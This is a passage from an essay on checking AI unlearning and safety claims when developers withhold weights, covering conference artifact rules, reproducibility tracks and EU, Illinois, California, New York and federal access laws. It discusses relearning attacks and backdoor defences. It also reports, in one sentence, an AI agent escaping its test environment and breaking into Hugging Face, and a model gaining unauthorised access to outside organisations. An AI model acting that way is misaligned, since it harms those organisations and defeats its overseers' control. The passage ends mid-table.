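Suppose that 60% of developers with honest motives for withholding weights would admit such a verifier, compared with 10% of those with self-serving motives, and that the reader initially considers the two motives equally likely. Admission should raise the reader's confidence in an honest motive from 50% to 86%, while refusal should lower it only to 31%. Refusal is weaker evidence because an honest developer may also refuse, for example because it is short of staff or worried about leaks.

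The terms on which a developer gives evaluators access matter as much as the offer of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer be able to redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator should say whether any redaction affects the conclusions, and a developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator its reasons. A developer that agrees to such terms before any tests are run risks its reputation.

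Anthropic has taken a risk of this kind, though not with weights. It gave METR non-public material for a review of its argument that automated research by its models posed very little catastrophic risk. METR publicly found, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The arrangement is some evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted only favourable reviews would have avoided it, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would let a critic try to restore a model's knowledge of virology.

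Readers should also ask who chose and paid the verifier. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers select and pay the agencies that rate them, which may encourage generous ratings. Even if every agency is unbiased, an issuer that consults several and publishes only the best rating will mislead investors. A developer could do the same with private testers, so a favourable report is stronger evidence if the developer announced the test beforehand and committed to publishing the result.

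A developer's other decisions can also help a reader judge why it withheld the weights. Withholding is less suspicious under a rule that predates the result than when the developer decided after seeing the test results. If a company publishes small research checkpoints but withholds commercial ones, that is consistent with protecting trade secrets. If it releases only the checkpoints that did well in private testing, that explanation looks like a pretext. When a developer says that supporting outside tests would cost too much, an outsider can test that explanation by offering to pay.

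## Conference rules on releasing code and models

Conferences have more leverage than readers over developers who withhold weights, because they can refuse to publish a paper. Yet in 2026, none of six leading conferences in computer security and machine learning required authors to publish weights in every case. The security conferences have the strictest rules. Machine-learning conferences, where the papers on RMU, circuit breakers, TAR and Deep Ignorance all appeared, ask for much less.

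Most of these rules also concern code more than weights, although a sceptic needs the treated model's weights to test the unlearning or robustness claim itself.

### The security conferences

The USENIX Security Symposium has the firmest rule. Its organiser, USENIX, introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and tightened it for 2026. Authors had to make their artifacts available to reviewers when they submitted the paper and list them in an "Open Science" appendix. If they left something out, they had to explain why. Acceptable reasons included licensing restrictions, possible harm to the people studied, and the risk that someone would misuse an attack before anyone had deployed a defence.

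Reviewers also had to accept the explanation. If they didn't, USENIX required the authors to share the artifact, or the paper would not be published. Authors with a good reason to withhold one artifact, such as a proprietary dataset, still had to publish the others, such as their source code. After provisional acceptance, a committee checked that the promised artifacts were permanently available, matched what the authors had originally submitted, and covered the paper's main contributions. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, a paper that failed this check lost its acceptance, even if the authors had only missed the deadline.

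USENIX's 2026 call for papers lists datasets, scripts, binaries and source code as examples of artifacts, but not models. The separate call for artifacts does include models, so weights count as artifacts when reviewers need them to evaluate the paper. For sensitive items, USENIX recommends restricted access on an archive such as Zenodo, where other researchers can ask the authors for a copy. Authors who restrict access to something that isn't sensitive lose their paper's acceptance.

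USENIX relaxed its rules for 2027. It now "encourages" authors to release their artifacts, including models, as far as data confidentiality and "industry protections" allow. But it asks them to show reviewers even the artifacts they will never publish, unless something like a non-disclosure agreement prevents it. In 2026, acceptance depended on authors keeping whatever they had given reviewers publicly available, which gave them a reason not to show reviewers a sensitive checkpoint. For 2027, that condition covers only artifacts that can be public, so a company that keeps its weights private has less reason to withhold them from reviewers.

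The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS, another leading security conference, also requires an Open Science appendix and includes models among the artifacts to list. CCS accepts much the same reasons for omitting artifacts and encourages authors to offer partial, synthetic or redacted versions instead. Reviewers may reject a paper if they need an artifact to evaluate a central contribution and the authors have neither provided it nor convincingly justified withholding it. After acceptance, however, CCS only encourages authors to put their artifacts in a permanent repository, so the rule helps reviewers more than later readers. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS, a related conference, also asks for an Open Science appendix and mentions models.

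The CCS rule suits datasets better than model weights. It lets authors provide a representative subset of an artifact if it is larger than about a gigabyte and they can't host it anonymously. Part of a dataset may be enough to check a method, but a model won't run without all its weights. Developers of even a 7-billion-weight model would have to find a suitable anonymous host or ask the conference chairs, who may be able to provide cloud storage.

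IEEE S&P, also among the leading security conferences, strongly encourages authors to share artifacts but doesn't require it. After a paper is accepted, its authors can ask a committee to award badges for artifacts that are publicly available, work as described, or reproduce the main results. The committee allows authors to delay release, for example while an exploit is under embargo, but won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that they never intend to release. IEEE S&P has kept this policy for 2027.

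Unlike S&P, USENIX will test proprietary artifacts in confidence, and its committee can award badges for working artifacts and reproduced results even if the public never gets access. The S&P policy is understandable, since its evaluators are volunteers and may not want to work on something nobody else can use. But it rules out an independent check in cases where readers can't do one themselves.

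IEEE S&P can also warn readers through the short review it publishes with each accepted paper, which gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns. Reviewers could point out there that nobody outside the company had tested the checkpoint. Authors can print a reply of up to 500 words.

### The machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors complete a checklist of 16 questions and publishes the answers with the paper. It rejects papers without the checklist, but authors can answer "no" to most questions if they give a proper justification.

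The fifth question on the NeurIPS paper checklist is whether the paper provides open access to its code and data. The guidelines list "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

The fourth question, which is more demanding, is whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the authors release code. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. If the contribution is a new model, other researchers need either access to it or a way to rebuild it. The developers of a closed model may limit access to registered users, for example, but there should still be "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

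A hosted model, a published checkpoint or detailed instructions can satisfy the checklist's reproducibility requirement. For a new algorithm, the paper need only make clear how to reproduce it, so a team that describes its contribution as an unlearning method can comply without releasing a checkpoint. A team that presents an unlearned model has to offer somewhat more. Shilov and colleagues' repository contains training scripts, which are the kind of material the checklist calls for, but no weights.

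In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) mentions weights among the materials that allow outside scrutiny and auditing. It also lists them among the materials that authors can supply to make their results reproducible, but it doesn't require them. Supplementary files can't exceed 100 megabytes, and a model with 7 billion weights is 140 times that size. But 128 adapters of the size described earlier would fit, since they would take up about 34 megabytes in total. Authors can link to larger files hosted elsewhere.

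ICML and ICLR, the other two big machine-learning conferences, put less pressure on authors. In 2026, ICML encouraged them to submit code and promised to consider reproducibility and whether code was easily available when making its decisions. ICLR made its reproducibility statement optional in 2026. For 2027, it encourages all authors to submit code, but reviewers don't have to look at it.

### Asking for verification and safeguards

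The eleventh question on the NeurIPS checklist concerns models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS wants authors who release such a model to include safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Authors who promised earlier in the checklist to give other researchers a way to verify their results must therefore also explain how they will keep the model from people who might misuse it.

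Developers could meet both requirements through gated access, where researchers apply for the weights or test the model on the developer's servers. Of the three suggested safeguards, only restricting access offers much protection for weights, because people who download a model can ignore the usage guidelines and remove the filter. Even restricted access fails if a recipient leaks the file.

The NeurIPS checklist makes withholding the easiest choice. Authors who publish a checkpoint have to think about misuse and defend their decision, while those who release nothing have nothing to safeguard and can justify withholding their code by calling it proprietary. NeurIPS could correct this by asking authors who withhold a model to explain what danger its release would add, given the models people can already download.

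Teams working on unlearning and defences have handled the two demands differently, though not necessarily in response to this checklist. Li's and O'Brien's teams published their models and withheld mainly the questions and text most useful to an attacker, so outsiders can still test the claims. Zloczower and colleagues withheld their models as a safeguard, which prevents much of that testing but adds very little safety, because the original models were public.

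### One unlearning paper at each conference

Suppose a company removes virology from its 70-billion-weight commercial model and reports a score of 26% on the WMDP biology questions. A university group applies the same method to a public model with 7 billion weights and gets the same score. Both teams are willing to publish their code but would rather not release the treated checkpoints.

At USENIX Security 2026, a company reporting unlearning results would have to list the model checkpoint as an artifact or persuade reviewers to excuse its absence. If it argued that releasing the checkpoint would be dangerous, it would have to admit some doubt about the unlearning or name another danger. The rules are less clear about commercial value. USENIX accepts licences and non-disclosure agreements as grounds for withholding, but a company that owns its model needs nobody's permission to release it.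 USENIX also recognises that authors can't always share proprietary datasets, and reviewers might well treat a proprietary model the same way.

The university group would find it harder to justify withholding its weights. Its base model is public and the licence probably allows modified copies, so neither hazard nor ownership is a good reason. Its best argument would be that reviewers can recreate the checkpoint from the code and the public model. A strict reviewer would reply that the recreated model might differ from the one in the paper, so the group would probably have to publish the weights.

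In 2027 the company could offer the checkpoint to USENIX reviewers in confidence and decline to publish it. CCS would require both teams to give reviewers the weights or a convincing reason for withholding them, but wouldn't require either team to publish the weights after acceptance. S&P wouldn't require either team to share anything, but neither could get a badge for its checkpoint without making it public.

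Anonymous review also makes it harder for a company to share a commercial model with reviewers, who aren't supposed to know who wrote the paper. The model may give its own name when asked, and its architecture could also identify the developer. The company could instead share a smaller model treated in the same way, but reviewers could then test only the method, not the claim about the commercial model.

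At NeurIPS, a company could offer registered researchers access through an API. That would probably satisfy the checklist, but researchers can't confirm through black-box queries that the knowledge is gone from the weights. A university group could publish its code and describe its work as a new algorithm. At ICML, releasing code would help both papers, and at ICLR even that would be voluntary.

| Conference | What reviewers get | Public release | Must the company publish its weights? | Must the university group? |
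|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | All necessary artifacts, or a reason they accept | Required, with restricted access for sensitive items | Not if reviewers accept its reason | Probably |
| USENIX Security 2027 | The same, including artifacts that will stay private | Required for submitted artifacts that can be public | No | Probably |
| ACM CCS 2026 | All necessary artifacts, or a convincing reason | Encouraged | No | No |
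| IEEE S&P 2027 | Artifacts strongly encouraged | Needed only for badges | No | No |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Some path to verification | Encouraged | No | No |
| ICML 2026 | Code encouraged and taken into account | Not required | No | No |
| ICLR 2027 | Code encouraged | Not required | No | No |

The last two columns are a judgement about how reviewers would apply the rules, and reviewers vary. But even the strictest conference would probably excuse the company. The rules put the most pressure on academics working with public models, who have the weakest reasons for withholding. This seems about right for public release. It is more worrying that, at most of these conferences, the company could also avoid showing the weights to anyone in confidence.

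### Whether rules and badges increase sharing

Optional badges don't seem to have made researchers share more. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 750 papers on machine-learning security from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no statistically significant difference in the availability of artifacts before and after the conferences introduced committees to evaluate them. However, evaluated artifacts worked more often than unevaluated ones.

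This is what we would expect if most authors who volunteer for evaluation would have shared their work anyway. The committees help them fix broken scripts and add missing instructions, but only a mandatory rule like the one at USENIX covers authors who don't apply. The higher success rate may also partly reflect who volunteers, since authors who know their code is messy are unlikely to ask strangers to run it.

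Sharing code doesn't guarantee that a defence was tested well. A review of 183 defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, found that about 80% came with code, but developers had tested only about 58% against an adaptive attacker. Between about 38% and 58% of the defences therefore had both. Where developers shared code but skipped the adaptive test, the code is mainly useful for letting outsiders run that test themselves.

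The 80% rate is encouraging, but it measures only code sharing. Code may be nearly as useful as a checkpoint for the image classifiers that backdoor researchers often study, but not for large language models, which few readers can afford to retrain. A conference could raise its code-sharing rate to 100% without making unlearning claims about large models much easier to check.

### AlphaFold 3

A well-known dispute over missing code and weights involved a journal. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but this paper came with only a written outline of the algorithm. Other scientists could use the model through a website that limited their daily predictions.

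More than a thousand researchers signed an open letter complaining that they couldn't properly test or build on the work. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception, arguing in part that journals should engage with private companies, which often don't publish their research at all. Within days of publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and offered the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only. By then, other groups had built similar models.

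The case shows that a company can share a commercially valuable model without giving it to everyone. The company let anyone download the code but decided who got the weights. A developer could do the same with an unlearned checkpoint, although this would be riskier for a frontier language model, which has many more uses than a protein model and could do more damage if it leaked.

However, the protest probably worked because thousands of biologists wanted to use AlphaFold 3. Hardly anyone needs an unlearned language model for their daily work. The few researchers who want to attack one are unlikely to get a thousand signatures, so they depend more on conferences enforcing their rules. The AlphaFold 3 case is not very encouraging there either, since *Nature* had a rule and waived it for a famous company with an important result.

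### A track for reproducing other people's work

Conferences can also reward people who check claims. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018, invites researchers to repeat published experiments and report the results. According to *MLRC 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), the challenge first became an official track of a major machine-learning conference at NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney.

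Authors submit their study to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviewing. If the journal accepts it, the track's organisers briefly check that it is suitable. The study stays in the journal's proceedings, and the authors present it at NeurIPS alongside the ordinary papers. The organisers welcome failed reproductions as much as successful ones, and they also welcome studies that test a claim in new settings. They recognise that reproducing a result earns little credit because the field usually rewards novelty, and they intend the official track to make this work more worthwhile.

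This is useful for unlearning research, where a careful relearning test is often more informative than another new method. Carlini complained in 2020 that conferences didn't accept negative results. NeurIPS now has this track and a category for negative results in its main programme, though it expects the bar for that category to be high.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers only claims published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. That includes TAR and Deep Ignorance but excludes the original RMU and circuit-breaker papers, which appeared in 2024, and anything a company publishes only on its own website. The track doesn't give researchers a right to another team's weights, so they may have to use a retrained model. The organisers strongly recommend that reproducers share their own code but don't require it.

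AI agents could do much of the work of reproducing results. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* for ICML 2026 invites people to have agents do this for the conference's papers. Each agent produces a logbook of its attempt, and judges rank the published logbooks on a leaderboard. Agents may soon make it routine to rerun the code from thousands of papers, which would expose broken scripts and scores that can't be reproduced. But if the checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model is missing, an agent with the code still needs someone to pay for the training.

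In 2026, USENIX invited papers that replicated earlier security results, including studies of why some replications fail. It has dropped the category for 2027 without giving a reason.

### Conditional acceptance

One proposal is for machine-learning conferences to copy USENIX and accept a paper only once a committee has checked that its artifacts are available. The main advantage is that conferences would no longer rely on promises to share, which the psychologists who withheld their data had also made. The check is likely to work better because it happens before publication, when authors still have a strong reason to comply.

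USENIX doesn't accept a link to GitHub or a personal website as permanent hosting, because the owner can delete the files later. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, isn't among the archives USENIX names, so developers might have to deposit a second copy elsewhere, which is only a nuisance for a small model.

A conference can't do much if authors can submit their papers elsewhere. A company that doesn't like the rules at USENIX can send the same paper to ICLR, where even releasing code is voluntary. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would have to act together, and they may be reluctant to lose papers from the companies with the largest models. A strict rule might also leave the public with no paper, which is worse than a detailed paper without weights.

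Conferences could avoid most of this with a narrower rule. It would require authors to release the treated checkpoint when the base model is already public or when they trained a small model on public text, and it would let them apply for an exception. The rule would cover the university group and the small models in the three Anthropic-linked papers, where the usual reasons for withholding are weakest, but not Claude or Gemini. Authors would mostly have to upload a file they already have.

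### Confidential review of artifacts

For commercial models, private review is more realistic than public release. At USENIX 2026, at least two committee members examined each artifact in confidence and could not keep any part of it afterwards. USENIX lets authors provide a live service or remote access to their own hardware, so a company does not have to send anyone the weights. The conference also sets aside about four weeks for evaluators and authors to work together.

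A frontier developer may not trust such a committee, because the evaluators are volunteers and some work for competitors. The 2026 committee at IEEE S&P, for instance, included people from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic would hardly want a rival's employee to run experiments on Claude, even under a strict promise of confidentiality. Conferences already exclude reviewers with conflicts of interest, but for valuable weights they would need to choose evaluators more carefully and probably use a contract with real penalties.

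The larger weakness is that a badge for reproduced results means only that someone ran the paper's experiments and got results that supported its main claims. RepNoise might easily have earned one. Its flaw came to light only when Qi and colleagues shuffled the attack examples, and an evaluator following the paper's instructions would have had no reason to do that.

Artifact review would therefore have to include at least one attack that the authors didn't choose. For an unlearning paper, an evaluator could run a relearning test on fresh data in several random orders. Time shouldn't be a problem for small models, since even the longest attack in Deep Ignorance took less than a day. Finding enough people who know how to attack a defence properly would be harder. The committee would also have to publish which attacks it tried, since readers couldn't learn much from a badge alone about how thoroughly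 the defence was tested.

### Credit for defences that survive

A badge for defences that survive an independent attack would reward authors directly for taking the risk. In the earlier example, where a public failure hurt three times as much as a success helped, an author needed to be 75% sure of the defence before releasing it. If a badge doubled the benefit of success, 60% would be enough.

The usual conference badges cover only whether an artifact is available, works and reproduces the reported results. A new badge for resistance to attack would have to state the attack and the date, for example that three outside teams failed to restore the model's virology knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in 2026. Otherwise readers might take it as a permanent guarantee, and developers would quote it long after better attacks had appeared. The conference would also have to choose the attackers,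 because authors could pick friends or people with little skill.

Attackers need a reason to take part as well. A conference could guarantee them a short publication whether or not the defence broke, so they would not have to break eight defences to get one paper. This would also document the defences that survived, making the published record of attacks less lopsided. It is probably the best of the three proposals for finding the truth and the one that would take the most resources to run.

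### Claims that never reach a conference

These rules apply only to people who submit a paper. Companies publish many of their safety claims in system cards, blog posts and reports on their own websites, where no reviewer can ask for the code or model. OpenAI described its filtering of the gpt-oss training data in a model card, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues published Anthropic's favourable filtering result on a company blog.

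Even a paper written for a conference can have most of its effect before review. NeurIPS lets authors post their work online under their own names before or during review, so journalists and other companies may already have repeated the claim by the time a committee asks about the weights. The preprint stays online even if the conference rejects the paper.

Conferences still have some influence over company researchers, many of whom want to publish in respected places and may later want university jobs. A strict release rule would give them an argument to use with their employers. But it wouldn't apply to claims that are never submitted to a conference. For example, Jerry Wei announced on X that filtering hadn't worked well enough for Anthropic.

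## Laws that give regulators and auditors access to weights

A regulator with a legal right to test a company's models can check safety claims that the company never submits to a conference for review. The European Union has had this right since August 2026, and its rules explicitly let it demand model weights. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California and New York mostly require disclosure, and several proposals in the US Congress would go further.

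Legislators did not write these laws with unlearning in mind, so this section applies each one to the same hypothetical case. A frontier developer announces that it has removed hazardous biology knowledge from its newest commercial model, and reports a score near 25% on the WMDP biology questions. To check the claim, a verifier would want the treated weights, the matched baseline, permission to retrain them, and the freedom to publish the result.

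### Who can ask under the EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The AI Office must first consult a board of the member states. It can then evaluate a model only if the information it has already requested is not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU.

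The biology claim could fit either ground. Help with biological weapons is a systemic risk, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. If a developer relies on unlearning to reduce this risk, the AI Office needs to know whether the unlearning worked.

Outside researchers can't invoke Article 92. Their best route is probably through the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if a simple majority agrees. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

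Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. A formal request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools" but not weights, so a developer might have argued that it didn't cover them. The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

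Access under the regulation can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. A developer could still argue in court that the regulation goes further than the Act allows, because the EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*).

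Weights are on the list, but the Commission can demand them only if the access is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". That should be easy to show for the biology claim, because no number of queries can confirm that knowledge has gone from the weights. The developer must also avoid technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed, so a developer couldn't agree to a relearning test and then make it run too slowly to finish.

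The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would keep a company from learning the test questions and adjusting its model to them. But companies also use logs to detect when somebody is copying weights, so a security team could reasonably object to losing them during this kind of test.

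### Experts and secrets

The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, or recruit others through an open call or procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who is no longer independent or who fails to protect secrets.

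The regulation requires the Commission to take these contracts into account but doesn't ban experts who have them. This seems sensible, because the few organisations that know how to test frontier models have mostly learned by working with the developers. A strict ban might leave the Commission with independent experts who have never tested a frontier model.

Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. If the Commission later opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it can make the developer justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version of each document. It can still disclose material the developer calls secret if an overriding interest justifies it, but it must first give the developer a week to object.

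### What refusal costs

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The paper gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but Article 101 applies the 3% or €15 million maximum to that offence too.

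The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose the fine, and each step it takes in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, if it finds apparent grounds for an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep the model off the market in the meantime, which a company about to launch its best model might fear more than the fine.

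### How the Commission has used its powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators.

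Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

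So far, the Commission has publicly used its power to ask questions but has not announced an Article 92 evaluation or a demand for anyone's weights. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are also inadequate, it would have the first of the two grounds for going further.

The slow start has several likely causes. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. The AI Office is also short of staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and thinks even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to help it. He cites a recommendation that the EU have at least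 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must also give the evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each word, and the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. This is much better than black-box access. A version with few mitigations might serve as the matched baseline if the developer treats unlearning as a mitigation and keeps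 the checkpoint from before it.

However, the code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it made reasonable efforts and found no suitable evaluator. The second exemption may be easy to use while qualified evaluators are scarce. The word "adequate" is also vague enough for a company to argue that queries are sufficient for a particular risk.

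The AI Office is now considering a more demanding arrangement called "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders would work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on the subject. It wants advice on what embedded evaluators should be free to publish, when a company may redact or delay their findings, and whether a report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions.

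### The biology claim in Brussels

If the treated model is on sale in the EU, the Commission could probably get its weights. It is less certain that the Commission could get the matched baseline, because the regulation requires access to all the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" needed for the evaluation. For an unlearned model, the Commission could argue that the checkpoint from just before the treatment is such an element, since the developer made the commercial model from it.

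The argument is much weaker for a model trained on filtered data. Its baseline would be a separate model, which the developer may never have trained and which the access rules don't require it to train. At the prices estimated earlier, training a baseline with 400 billion weights would cost about $68 million.

The Commission may ask for whatever access a developer's employees have. That would include fine-tuning, since the developer's own researchers can fine-tune its models, although the regulation doesn't mention retraining explicitly. If the Commission had the weights, it could also retrain the model itself for a few thousand dollars in computing.

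The main weakness is that the results may not be published. The experts work for the Commission and owe it secrecy, so they can't freely publish their findings, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish them. The Commission could announce that a model had regained its knowledge of virology after brief retraining, which would reveal no trade secret, but it could also raise the matter privately with the developer. The public might then learn of the failure only if it led to a fine or a recall.

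### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Most of it applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with this part of the law.

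The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. This probably does not include weights. The Act defines "model weight" and uses the term elsewhere, such as in its rules on protecting unreleased weights, but not in the audit clause. Legislators could easily have added it there if they had wanted auditors to receive weights. In most cases the auditor will be checking whether the company followed its own procedures, and can do that using records of meetings and tests.

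An auditor could make two arguments for access to the weights. First, if a company's framework promised to retrain the model to confirm that hazardous knowledge was gone, the auditor might need to repeat a test to see whether the company had done this properly. Second, and more ambitiously, the auditor could argue that the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that a company arguably makes one if it wrongly says its model no longer has dangerous knowledge of biology. The auditor might then need the model to check the statement.

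But the ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested its unlearning with ordinary methods and believed the results would probably be exempt, even if a better attack recovered everything the developer had tried to remove. Because the audit would examine what the company knew and did, rather than what a relearning test could recover from the model, a company could pass every audit even if its research claim was wrong.

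The Act protects secrets fairly thoroughly. A company can make the auditor work on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These rules would suit a test of the weights well, if an auditor ever ran one. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the findings, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, so readers could see whether anyone had examined the model itself, unless the company redacted those details. State officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

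The Act's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%. The Act penalises failing to have the required audit, but doesn't list withholding materials from the auditor as a separate offence. To penalise a developer for withholding them, the state's attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials was not the one the law required.

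### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resemble the Illinois law, but neither requires an outside audit. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to a comparison by Wilson Sonsini. These duties might make a company word its biology claim more carefully, but they would not give a verifier access to the weights.

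California's law protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. An employee who knew that a retraining test had restored the model's virology knowledge could in some circumstances tell the state. Such a report may be the most likely way for either state to find out.

### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals were under consideration in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

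An evaluation under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would properly test the biology claim only if the evaluators could retrain the model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could give regulators leverage even without an explicit right to weights, because a company eager to launch would have good reason to let them run a relearning test.

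The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it seems best suited to the biology claim, because an evaluator could test the treated checkpoint and its baseline on site, if the terms of access allowed retraining. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that developers hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper.

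Dario Amodei also called for evaluators inside laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not withhold weights mainly to avoid embarrassment, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to ask for compulsory inspectors. But he was proposing a law for all frontier developers, and a sceptic could reply that Anthropic could offer such access to its own checkpoints without waiting for one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

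### Access by agreement

For now, American and British officials rely on agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the US government's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. The Trump administration still prefers voluntary engagement, according to Wilson Sonsini's summary of its June 2026 executive order. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reports.

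A company may voluntarily show more to a government team it trusts than to one that arrives with a legal demand. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had let the American and British institutes test configurations ranging from unprotected models to fully safeguarded ones. The institutes could therefore compare these configurations, which the public can't do. However, comparing a model with and without its classifiers doesn't isolate the effect of unlearning, because the knowledge may be missing or hidden in both versions.

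The company also decides how long the testers get, which is sometimes less than a week. It can refuse a request to retrain the model, or make secrecy a condition of access. In the biology case, the verifier would have to persuade the developer to allow the test most likely to disprove the developer's claim.

### The same claim under each regime

| Regime | Treated weights? | Matched baseline? | Retraining? | Publishing the result? |
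|---|---|---|---|---|
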